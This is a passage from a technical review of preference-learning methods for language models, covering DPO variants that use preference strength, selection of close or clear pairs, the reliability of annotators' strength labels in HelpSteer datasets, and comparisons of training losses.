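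With a Llama 3 base model, AMaPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.4%, compared with 22.0% for SimPO. The ablations are less consistent. When Deng and colleagues dropped the rule that gives above-average pairs no offset, the win rate fell to 22.3% for the base model but rose from 46.1% to 48.6% for an instruction-tuned model, whose MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7.

The method of Chittepu and colleagues compares two preferences and uses the gap of the weaker one as the offset for the stronger. Only the stronger preference receives an update, so this method also favors clear pairs. If preferences are matched at random, one stronger than 90% of the dataset gets nine times as many updates as one stronger than only 10%. To keep training stable, the method caps the offset and computes it with a slowly changing copy of the model.

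The first version of the method took its comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores and was used to train a 3-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model scored this model's answers above those of a DPO model 62.4% of the time. A second version compared every pair with the same number of weaker ones, which gave weak preferences more influence. It ranked 80% of held-out pairs correctly, against 71% for the first version and for DPO, but its answers scored above the DPO model's only 57.8% of the time.

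Chittepu and colleagues also replaced the judgments of strength with coin tosses. Win rates fell for both versions, so the judgments had helped raise them. The second version's accuracy rose slightly, so its advantage in accuracy probably came from the choice of pairs.

### A weight from a reward model

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, aims to amplify close pairs and dampen clear ones. Despite its name, the method multiplies the DPO loss by a weight and does not subtract an offset. The weight is

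w = σ(c·s) / σ(s),

where s is the gap that a separately trained reward model assigns. The factor c is above 1 when s is within a threshold of zero and below 1 beyond it.

If a pair had many labels, in the proportions that the reward model predicts, a share σ(s) of them would favor the first response. The weights turn this share into σ(c·s), so training settles on a gap of c·s instead of s. With c = 4, a predicted gap of 0.5 becomes a target of 2.

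A real pair usually has one label, so only its weight matters. The table uses a factor of 4 for close pairs and 0.5 for clear ones.

| Reward model's gap s | Factor c | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.42 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| −8 | 0.5 | 1, by a special rule |

The weights hardly reduce the influence of clear pairs. If the reward model agrees with the label, the weight can't fall below one half, whatever the value of c. The method most affects close pairs where the reward model contradicts the label, which it almost removes from the data.

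The special rule sets the weight to 1 when the reward model contradicts the label by more than the threshold. Without it, the weight in the last row would be 54, and in Rho's stress test such weights made the gradients grow by orders of magnitude. But the rule also removes most of the damping intended for clear pairs, even in the idealized case with many labels. For a clear pair with s at 8, the intended target is 4, but with the rule, the forces from many labels balance at 7.98.

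Rho tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model, using a language model as the judge. The method's net win rate against DPO, which is its share of wins minus its share of losses, was between 31 and 35%. Rho then compared DPO and partial versions of the method with the untrained model. The version that only amplified close pairs had a net win rate of 80 to 83%, the version that only dampened clear pairs had 48 to 52%, and DPO had 42 to 45%.

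Rho concludes that learning aggressively from subtle preferences matters most. But the amplifying version also gives almost no weight to every close pair whose label the reward model rejects, so its success may instead come from removing doubtful labels. A version that raised the weight of close pairs without lowering any would separate the two effects.

### A different β for close pairs

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) adjust β according to the model's own estimate of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They found that the best β depended on the data. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on human-labeled conversations, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with a small model's output, a larger β helped. They attribute this to the larger gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses,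 but the rejected responses also came from a different source, so the trained model could have learned to recognize their style.

Their formula for a single pair is

βᵢ = β₀ [1 + α(Δᵢ − Δ₀)],

where β₀ is the ordinary value, Δ₀ a running average of the gaps and α a constant between 0 and 1. Close pairs get a smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference model. At first, however, a smaller β weakens the push. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-ratio difference is 0.025 for a β of 0.05 and 0.075 for a β of 0.15 when that difference is 0. At a difference of 20, the values are 0.013 and 0.007, so the pair with the smaller β now has the stronger push.

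Adjusting β for each pair made training unstable. One likely reason is that, as Rho points out, the formula can produce a negative β for a badly misranked pair, and the loss then pushes the gap in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues therefore compute one β per batch from the average gap. The average of 64 randomly chosen gaps varies only an eighth as much as a single gap, so if gaps have a standard deviation of 1, β typically changes by an eighth or less. Clear and close pairs in the same batch get the same β.

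Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% on several model sizes. Such a small change in β seems unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Their method also filters each batch by sampling pairs near the average gap most often, which leaves out most pairs with very large or very negative gaps. This filter may contribute more than the change in β.

The table compares each method with the loss it modifies.

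| Method | Source of the score | Place in the loss | Pairs with a stronger push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Judge's ratings or readers' votes | Soft label | Clear |
| Sun and colleagues | Model in training | Offset | Clear |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Comparisons of pairs, and model in training | Offset | Clear |
| Deng and colleagues | Model in training | Offset | Below-average gaps, including misranked pairs |
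| Rho | Reward model | Weight | Close, if the reward model agrees with the label |
| Wu and colleagues | Model in training | β | Batches of close pairs, late in training |

### Discarding close pairs

A developer can use the score to choose which pairs to train on, rather than to change the loss. For Llama 3, Meta used human labels instead to discard pairs of similar responses.

Clear pairs should provide more training signal because fewer of their labels cancel out. At a true gap of 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 55 of 100 labels favor the better response and 45 favor the other, leaving a net 10 for the better response. At a gap of 3, about 95 favor the better response and 5 the other, leaving a net 90. At the start of training, a label on a clear pair therefore provides about nine times as much signal as one on a close pair.

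Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, found this pattern in an image generation model. They produced four images per prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained with DPO on different selections of the six possible pairs. The pair with the largest score gap gave the fastest progress and the best final result, the pair with the smallest gap gave the worst, and all six pairs together came in between. In their example, the four scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Three of the six pairs then compare images of almost equal quality, but DPO treats them the same as the other three.

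Text data show a similar trend. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in GPT-4's ratings and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 pairs from each. Training on the group with the largest differences produced the best answers, and training on the group with the smallest produced the worst.

Near-ties are common in this dataset. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *DPL* that GPT-4 rated the two responses equally in about 17% of pairs. Pang and colleagues count 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs, or 12%, in which the ratings differ by less than half a point. Such estimates depend on the dataset version and the cut-off.

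Pang and colleagues argue against discarding these pairs. They first train with DPO on the other pairs, starting with the clearest, and then use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate the preferred responses in the close pairs. This avoids a known problem with DPO, which can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one's falls faster. Nath and colleagues similarly drop the comparison and keep only the imitation when both responses are good and have equal ratings.

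With a Llama 3 base model, the combined method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. Widening the imitation stage to pairs that differed by up to 1.5 points reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 3.8%.

These results show that close pairs can contain useful responses, but not that the comparisons between those responses are useful. The imitation stage ignores the rejected response, so a model could learn just as much from the same preferred responses without the comparisons.

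### Which gap should be large

Other studies recommend training on difficult pairs. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap. On four datasets, models trained on these pairs beat models trained on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. *HPS* (2025) applies a related idea to prompts with several rejected responses and concentrates the loss on the rejected response with the highest reward.

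Much of the disagreement arises because the papers measure two different kinds of gap. Chen, Pang and their colleagues measured the difference in a judge's or reward model's scores, which estimates how much better one response is. Qi and colleagues measured the gap in a language model trained with DPO, which shows how well such a model has learned the preference. A pair can have a large gap by the first measure and a small one by the second.

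Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two measures and select the pairs with the highest values of

|s| − |Δ|,

where s comes from a reward model and Δ from the model that they are about to train. Before DPO starts, every implicit reward gap is 0, so they compute Δ with SimPO's reward. They kept the top 40% of the pairs and compared the results with a random 40%. Selecting by large s alone or small Δ alone helped, and the combination helped most. It raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 and 6.2 points for their two models. The subtraction assumes that the two gaps have the same unit, so its result depends on β. A small β makes the selection follow s, and a large one makes it follow Δ.

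| Gap in the scores | Gap in the model | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large, same direction | The model has already learned the preference |
| Large | Near zero | The model has not yet learned a clear preference |
| Large | Large, opposite direction | The model or the scorer is wrong |
| Small | Near zero | The responses are about equally good |

Selection methods still conflict over pairs that a model ranks the wrong way round. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so they select these pairs first. Huang and colleagues use the absolute value of the gap and pass over these pairs. SelectiveDPO, which Pang and colleagues test, discards the pairs with the highest DPO loss on held-out data, which are the ones Qi and colleagues would choose.

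Label noise can explain how both choices might work. If 10% of labels are wrong and a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the label errors, the model contradicts a wrong label in 9% of all pairs and a correct label in another 9%. Half the labels among the misranked pairs are therefore wrong, compared with 10% in the whole dataset. If instead 5% of labels are wrong and the model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, the share falls to 11%. Misranked pairs are thus valuable when the labels are much more reliable than the model, and harmful otherwise.

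Qi and colleagues justify selecting pairs with small gaps by pointing out that these pairs have larger gradients. That argument applies to the model that produced the gaps, but they usually train a different one. DPO initially gives every pair the same weight in the new model's gradient. The selection can still work if models find the same pairs difficult. *Less is More* (2025) gives some evidence that they do, because it found a strong correlation between the implicit gaps of models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

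The source of the responses also varies. SimPO's datasets, which Huang and colleagues used, pair the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, so a reward model has removed many near-ties before the selection starts. The original UltraFeedback responses came from a range of language models. Model size is less likely to explain these differences, at least between Huang and Pang, whose main experiments both used models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The measure of success matters too, since the version by Chittepu and colleagues that emphasized weak preferences ranked pairs better but produced worse answers.

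### The scorer's errors in the loss

A reward model trained on the same choices adds no observations of people, so the gap it computes is not independent evidence of what they prefer. The model can still correct individual mistakes by pooling similar pairs, but it has the same limits as the choices it was trained on. A large gap may reflect only that nearly everyone chose the response without a typing error.

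The gap under the model being trained is an even weaker guide to strength. Suppose two preferences are equally strong but the model learns one faster. γ-PO and AMaPO both adjust the offsets without using any information about the annotators. γ-PO gives a larger offset to the pair learned faster, which widens the difference between the two pairs, while AMaPO gives an offset to the pair learned more slowly, which helps narrow it.

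Ratings from a separate judge add information, but they also add the judge's errors. Huang and colleagues describe a pair in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model preferred the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a rule based on that difference would have treated this pair as one of the most valuable. Subtracting the absolute gaps gives 0.7, below the average of 1.3 for that measure. But using absolute values would also reject a pair with the same gaps in which the reward model was right and the language model confidently wrong, because the two cases produce identical numbers.

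Judges also disagree about strength. *Less is More* reports that pairs with the largest gaps under one reward model can be ambiguous under another with similar benchmark accuracy. When Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of two preferences was stronger, its answers matched the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores 75.4% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

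Evaluation can hide these errors if it uses a similar judge. If GPT-4 rates long answers too highly, length increases the score differences in UltraFeedback, and a method that uses those differences trains the model to write longer answers. GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, so the longer answers may score higher there even if they are no better.

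## How reliable annotators' strength labels are

Asking people how much better a response is avoids the errors of a model's scores, but people make errors of their own and use the same words differently. Dataset developers usually measure agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D / D₀.

D is the average squared difference between two annotators' labels for the same pair, and D₀ is the same average for labels from randomly matched pairs. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1.

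### Agreement before and after cleaning

The labels in HelpSteer2-Preference came from the same project as an earlier set of ratings, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The project hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the data company Scale AI. Each annotator rated two responses to a prompt, one after the other, on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The vendor removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The project discarded about half of all annotations, and agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.791.

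In the same task, after rating both responses, the annotators chose one of the preference options. Wang and colleagues report kappa for these labels at three stages:

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All raw labels | 0.489 |
| The three most similar labels for each pair, without pairs where these spread by more than two points | 0.843 |
| As above, without pairs whose average rounds to 0 | 0.878 |

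The spread rule removed 10% of the pairs, and the rule about averages removed 22% of the rest.

The raw figure applies to a developer who collects one label per pair. When two annotators use each category at similar rates, weighted kappa (κ) is close to the correlation between their labels, here about 0.49. Averaging several labels per pair improves reliability. If annotators' errors are independent, a standard psychometric formula gives the correlation between the average of three labels and the average of three others as 3κ/(1 + 2κ), or 0.74.

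The two later figures partly measure the filter, which removes disagreement before anyone calculates kappa. Suppose that three annotators choose among the six labels at random, without reading the responses. In 28% of cases, their labels happen to lie within two points of each other, and the filter keeps only those pairs. The surviving labels have a kappa of 0.83, which rises to 0.86 once the averaged ties are gone. (The values are 0.76 and 0.77 if the calculation counts −1 and 1 as one step apart instead of two.)

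Additional annotators make the filter more lenient. With four random labels, 67% of pairs pass. With five, every pair passes, because at least three labels always favor the same response, and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart. Suppose two annotators consider one response much better (−3) and three prefer the other (1, 2 and 3). The filter keeps only the three positive labels, and the dataset records a 2, which doesn't reflect the two annotators' strong disagreement.

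In HelpSteer2, 90% of the annotated pairs passed the filter, compared with about 43% expected from random labels, so the annotators were not guessing. The 43% estimate assumes that a fifth of the samples had five annotators and the rest had three, which fits the average of 3.41 annotators per sample.

The kappa of 0.878 still greatly overstates agreement on strength. In the final data, the three labels for a pair always favor the same response, so even random strengths would give a kappa of 0.86, or 0.77 with the other way of counting steps, if all strengths were equally common. Under the same assumption of equally common strengths, 0.878 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.47 for strength alone, depending on how steps are counted. Even this range overstates agreement, because the labels are the three most similar ones.

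The same group at NVIDIA used the filter again for a larger dataset with more than 6,400 annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.890, which they credit to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter. They compare it with the older dataset's 0.878, but their analysis includes the averaged ties, so 0.843 is the closer match.

### Preferences and ratings

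In HelpSteer2-Preference, the final preference score correlates at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. Those ratings differ by three or four points for 93% of the strongest preferences and by one point for 58% of slight preferences.

This correlation shows that annotators were consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they were right. The same people rated the responses and then gave their preferences in the same task, so an annotator who misread a response would carry the mistake into the preference. The correlation is also between averages over several people after filtering, and individual labels would match less closely. In HelpSteer3, a correlation would be even weaker evidence, because annotators were instructed to base preference strength on the difference in helpfulness.

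Preference judgments capture some differences that helpfulness ratings miss. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues connect this with survey research from 2000, in which people who had to rank items gave more differentiated answers than people who rated them. If two responses both deserve a 3 on a five-point scale, an annotator can still record a small difference between them by marking one "slightly better".

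### Do strong labels predict what others will choose?

If a strength label contains information about a pair, a second annotator should agree more often with a strong preference than with a slight one. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3. They held out one annotator's label at a time, kept the case if the remaining annotators all favored the same response, and checked whether the held-out annotator favored it too. They grouped the cases by the average strength of the remaining labels. The last column of the table is calculated for labels chosen at random and passed through the dataset's filter.

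| Average strength of the remaining labels | Held-out labels | Agreement in HelpSteer3 | Agreement with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers found a difference of 3.65 percentage points between the strongest and weakest groups (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). They conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible choices, and caution that the 100% figures apply only when the remaining annotators agree with each other.

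The filter forces those figures to be 100%. The three retained labels may span at most two points, and −1 and 2 are three points apart, so a dissenting label can remain only beside two "slightly better" labels. If either of the other labels is a 2 or a 3, the filter either drops the pair or replaces the dissenting label with one closer to the others.

The published counts fit this explanation exactly. The weakest group contains 118 dissenting labels. A pair with one dissenter yields one usable case instead of three, because holding out either of the other labels leaves two that disagree. The audit covers 2,467 pairs, which would yield 7,401 cases if everyone agreed. Subtracting two for each of the 118 pairs leaves 7,165, the number Khorasani and colleagues report.

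The rule also affects part of the weakest group. Dissent is impossible when the remaining labels are 1 and 2, which average 1.5. The group's mean strength of 1.229 implies that the remaining labels are both 1 in about 1,750 cases, and agreement among these is about 93%. All 118 pairs with a dissenter average a third of a point, which rounds to 0, so they are dropped from the training data as ties. Among the pairs left, agreement in the audit would be 100% at every strength.

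The significance test does not help, because shuffling strengths among pairs breaks the link between strength and agreement that the filter created. Even random labels would pass the test after filtering. The audit therefore cannot show whether strong labels predict agreement in unfiltered data. A fair audit would need every original label, including those the filter discarded.

### Why annotators disagree

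*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed labels from before the filter. It used the individual HelpSteer2 ratings for about 12,000 pairs and a second dataset, MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. MultiPref's annotators could declare a tie or call their preference slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, the paper treated a one-point difference between the two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

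Annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Before filtering, 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of the MultiPref pairs had one annotator who significantly preferred the first response and another who significantly preferred the second.

The researchers then read pairs with conflicting preferences and identified the causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
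|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

One person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one. The categories also involve judgment, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified 50 pairs from each dataset (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

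*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation from random variation. This distinction matters when cleaning labels, because dropping an outlier improves a label if the annotator clicked the wrong button, but hides a division in the population if the annotator prefers short answers. Removing annotators who often disagree with others hides such divisions on a larger scale.

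Strength labels can help detect such divisions when a pair has several labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts an average and a variance for each response, with fixed thresholds between ties, slight preferences and significant ones. They measured how well it separated divisive pairs from the rest on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. They also tested an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on all the labels, using a small reward gap as the sign of a divisive pair. It scored 0.438 and 0.489, though it ranked responses about as accurately as the new model. An earlier model that also predicted variances, but was trained only on which response won, scored 0.549 and 0.573, so most of the gain on HelpSteer2 came from predicting variances.

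### Some people use stronger words

Scale AI supplied HelpSteer3's annotators for general, science and programming prompts, and the company Translated supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. The Scale AI labels cluster around "better" in both directions, while the multilingual labels cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give firmer judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and so produced responses of more similar quality. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, where users posted conversations with early versions of ChatGPT.

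A comparison with the older dataset suggests that neither explanation is enough by itself:

| Dataset | Vendor | Main source of prompts | Most common averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, programming | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat, a newer collection | Near −2 and 2 |

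The first and third rows have the same vendor and the same source of prompts but different patterns. Programming answers may differ more in quality, because code either works or fails. The guidelines also changed between the two datasets. The newer ones allow "slightly better" for a difference of up to one point in helpfulness, "better" for one or two points and "much better" for two or more. An annotator who sees a one-point difference can therefore choose either "slightly better" or "better", and habit or a vendor's training can influence the choice.

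Kappa is 0.857 for the multilingual subset and 0.896 for the general one, but this difference doesn't show whether one vendor's annotators were more reliable, because kappa measures disagreement relative to the overall spread of the labels. The averaged labels have a standard deviation of 1.70 in the multilingual subset and 2.04 in the general one, so more cautious labeling alone would lower the multilingual kappa.

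Psychometricians use the term response style for a person's tendency to favor the extreme or the middle categories of a scale, whatever the question. Tutz and Berger (2020), in *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable*, model it with one number that stretches or shrinks all the thresholds together. If the standard thresholds for the three strengths are 0, 1 and 2, an annotator with style δ has thresholds of

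0, 1 + δ and 2 + 2δ,

with the same values in the other direction. A δ of 1 reproduces the strict annotator from the earlier example (0, 2 and 4), and a δ of −0.5 the lenient one (0, 0.5 and 1). This needs one parameter per person, while a model with separate thresholds for everyone needs many more.

Tutz and Berger tested the idea on a survey in which 2,225 people around Naples rated how safe they felt in the street on a ten-point scale. Their model let the thresholds vary with age, gender, residence and education. It fitted much better than a model with the same thresholds for everyone, and letting every threshold vary separately did not significantly improve the fit further. The model with the same thresholds for everyone also estimated larger differences in how safe the groups felt, which suggests that ignoring response styles can distort the differences a survey is meant to measure.

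The size of the effect may differ between surveys of feelings and comparisons of two texts. Estimates of annotator-specific thresholds also depend on knowing who gave each label and on annotators judging the same or comparable pairs.

### Whose strong preferences count

Response styles matter most when strength acts as a weight. Suppose the strict and the lenient annotator both judge pairs with a reward gap of 1.5, and the loss gives their labels weights of 1, 2 and 3. Under the threshold model, the strict annotator's labels get an average weight of 1.49, and the lenient annotator's get 2.55. They see the same differences and choose the better response equally often, but the lenient annotator has 1.7 times as much influence on the model.

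If annotators who use the scale differently also prefer different responses, those who choose stronger labels can prevail. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 3, a 40% minority that said "much better" outweighed a 60% majority that said "slightly better". That was the right result because the minority had noticed a dangerous mistake. But the labels would have been identical if the minority had just used stronger words, and it would then have prevailed only because of its word choice.

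Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, have long been wary of comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Kenneth Arrow's classic 1951 framework uses only each person's ranking, because he thought such comparisons had no meaning. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss also ignores differences in strength, since every label counts the same at a given gap between the two responses' scores. As a result, a large majority with a trivial preference outvotes a small minority with a serious one.

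A developer could compromise by normalizing each person's labels, dividing every weight by that annotator's average weight. This would give the strict and the lenient annotator equal influence over the whole dataset while keeping the differences among each person's own labels. But it assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong on average. An expert who notices serious errors that others miss would lose influence for using "much better" more often, and an annotator who uses that label for every pair would still have the same weight on all of them. The developer also has to decide whether annotators are reporting their own preferences or all estimating the same quality. Equal influence is fair in the first case, but in the second there is no reason to give a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one.

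### Ranking labels within one annotator

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid comparing labels between people. Their method ranks the preferences of a single annotator by strength, and training then makes the reward gaps follow that ranking. For a clear preference with gap Δ₁ and a slight one with gap Δ₂, it maximizes

[e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1)] · σ(Δ₂).

The first factor is large when the clear preference's reward gap exceeds both zero and the slight preference's gap. The second is the Bradley–Terry probability of the slight preference. If the clear preference has a gap of 2 and the slight one a gap of 1, the product is 0.49, and it falls to 0.22 if the gaps are swapped. This method doesn't require choosing how many units of reward a "clear" preference is worth. A preference that isn't paired with another gets the ordinary loss.

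The researchers trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, using one randomly selected annotator's choice for each pair. They compared several sources for the ranking and tested the models on RewardBench 2. Each score is an average over 30 training runs.

| Source of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry loss) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Time spent on the annotation | 47.2 |
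| The annotator's own label, slight or clear | 53.2 |
| Agreement score from all four annotators | 55.6 |

The annotators' own labels did much better than a random order, so they contain some information. However, their gain of 0.6 points over the ordinary loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). A third of the preferences had no partner with a different label, which limited how much the labels could help. Kaufmann and colleagues add that self-reported strength is noisy.

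The agreement score raised the result by 3.0 points, and models that used it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary loss. The score is itself built from four strength labels. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as ½, subtracts the preferences for the other response, and divides by four. The comparison is therefore mainly between one person's label and the average of four. By the same psychometric formula as before, averaging four labels raises a reliability of 0.27, MultiPref's kappa, to 0.59. Collecting more labels per pair may improve a strength-based objective's results more than refining the objective would, although four labels cost four times as much as one.

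### Response time

People usually decide faster when one option is much better, so an annotator's decision time could measure preference strength without an extra question. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) relates decision time to strength using the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations. The annotator chooses when the evidence reaches ½ or −½.

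With these boundaries, the probability of choosing the better response is σ(Δ), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The average decision time is tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ).

| Reward gap Δ | Share choosing the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.190 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.120 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.062 |

Times are most informative where choices are least informative. Between gaps of 4 and 8, the share of choices hardly changes but the average time halves. Writing p for the share, the two formulas combine into

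Δ = (p − ½) / average time,

so the gap follows from two averages, without any need to find the rare annotator who disagrees. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses this kind of relation to infer the rewards of a new type of person from a few examples, and proves that choices alone cannot do this in general. Its method assumes several annotators with the same preferences. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) designs a loss that combines choices and times so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned rewards.

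Response times have the same problem as labels, because people differ in speed and caution. On a pair with a gap of 1, an annotator who waits for twice as much evidence takes 0.76 on average, more than three times as long as in the table. That annotator is also right 88% of the time instead of 73%. Comparing the two annotators' raw times would wrongly suggest that the more careful one had the weaker preference.

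Kaufmann and colleagues simulated annotators who worked at very different speeds. When the simulated response times were otherwise free of noise, ranking them within each annotator raised the reward model's accuracy from 77.7%, the result without response times, to 82.1%. Ranking them across all annotators lowered it to 73.3%. With noisier times from a drift-diffusion model, the gain from ranking within annotators shrank to 1.4 percentage points.

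On MultiPref, real annotation times did no better than a random order, even though the researchers compared only times from the same annotator on texts of similar length. The recorded time covered much more than the choice, since annotators also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and wrote justifications. A clear preference may take longer to justify when there are more faults to describe.

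## Comparisons of the objectives on the same data

Scores from different studies are not comparable because the base models, length of training and tests differ. The useful figures are the differences between objectives within one study, provided that only the objective changed.

### A 70-billion-parameter reward model

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model on HelpSteer2-Preference with three losses: the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the offset loss and their weighted loss. The offset or weight was the annotators' score of 1, 2 or 3. They then repeated the comparison from a better starting point, a regression model they had trained to predict the helpfulness ratings of single responses. The table gives overall scores on RewardBench.

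| Starting point | Plain | Offset | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The weight adds 1.2 points in the first row and 1.0 in the second, while the offset adds nothing in the first and 0.3 in the second. The better starting point adds about as much as the weight, since the plain loss from that starting point matches the weighted loss from the other one.

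The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on preference pairs. Further training with the plain loss lowered its score, the offset left it unchanged, and only the weight improved it. The model had also already learned about preference strength from the helpfulness ratings, because the difference between two ratings closely follows the preference score. The second row is therefore not a clean comparison of training with and without information about strength.

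The paper's best reward model scored 94.1 and was built from the weighted model, which scored 93.7. Wang and colleagues took the change in parameters from the regression model to the weighted model and extended it by a factor of 1.52, after trying 28 factors. They did this only for the weighted loss, so the 0.4-point gain can't be compared with results for the other two losses.

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 92 has a standard error of roughly half a point. In the first row, the offset raised the safety score by 4.1 points and lowered the reasoning score by 3.1, but left the overall score unchanged. The weight raised the score on difficult conversations by 3.2 points and lowered the reasoning score by 1.9. An overall gain of about one point is small compared with these category changes, and the table has only one score for each loss.

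RewardBench itself has faults. For some of its difficult conversations, GPT-4 chose the answer that counts as correct. Wang and colleagues' best model was within 2.2 points of a leading rival on the parts that people labeled, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the parts that GPT-4 labeled. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later paper by the same group, described RewardBench as saturated and affected by artifacts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a second average that excludes RewardBench because of known data contamination.

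Wang and colleagues also used the three losses in DPO:

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Plain | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Offset | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Weight | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

The researchers call the weighted version the best. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are well within the standard error of 1.7 points, and those on Arena-Hard are tiny compared with intervals of almost 3 points on either side. Their claim therefore depends on MT-Bench, which they also used to choose checkpoints.

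The comparison also confounds the loss with β, which was 0.01 for the plain version and 0.001 for the other two. At 0.001, a reward gap of 1 requires a log-ratio difference of 1,000, so the gaps probably stayed close to 0. If so, the offset loss gave the three kinds of pair nearly equal weights, about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. This run therefore provides little evidence about what an offset does when the gaps are large enough to approach it.

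### Six losses on two datasets

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a wider comparison with 36 reward models, one for each combination of six losses, three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which also checks whether a reward model scores a wrong answer higher because of its style. The table shows the published scores for each loss, averaged over the datasets and base models. The last column counts how many of the 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark each loss won.

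| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best of the six losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 of 12 |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 of 12 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 of 12 |
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 of 12 |
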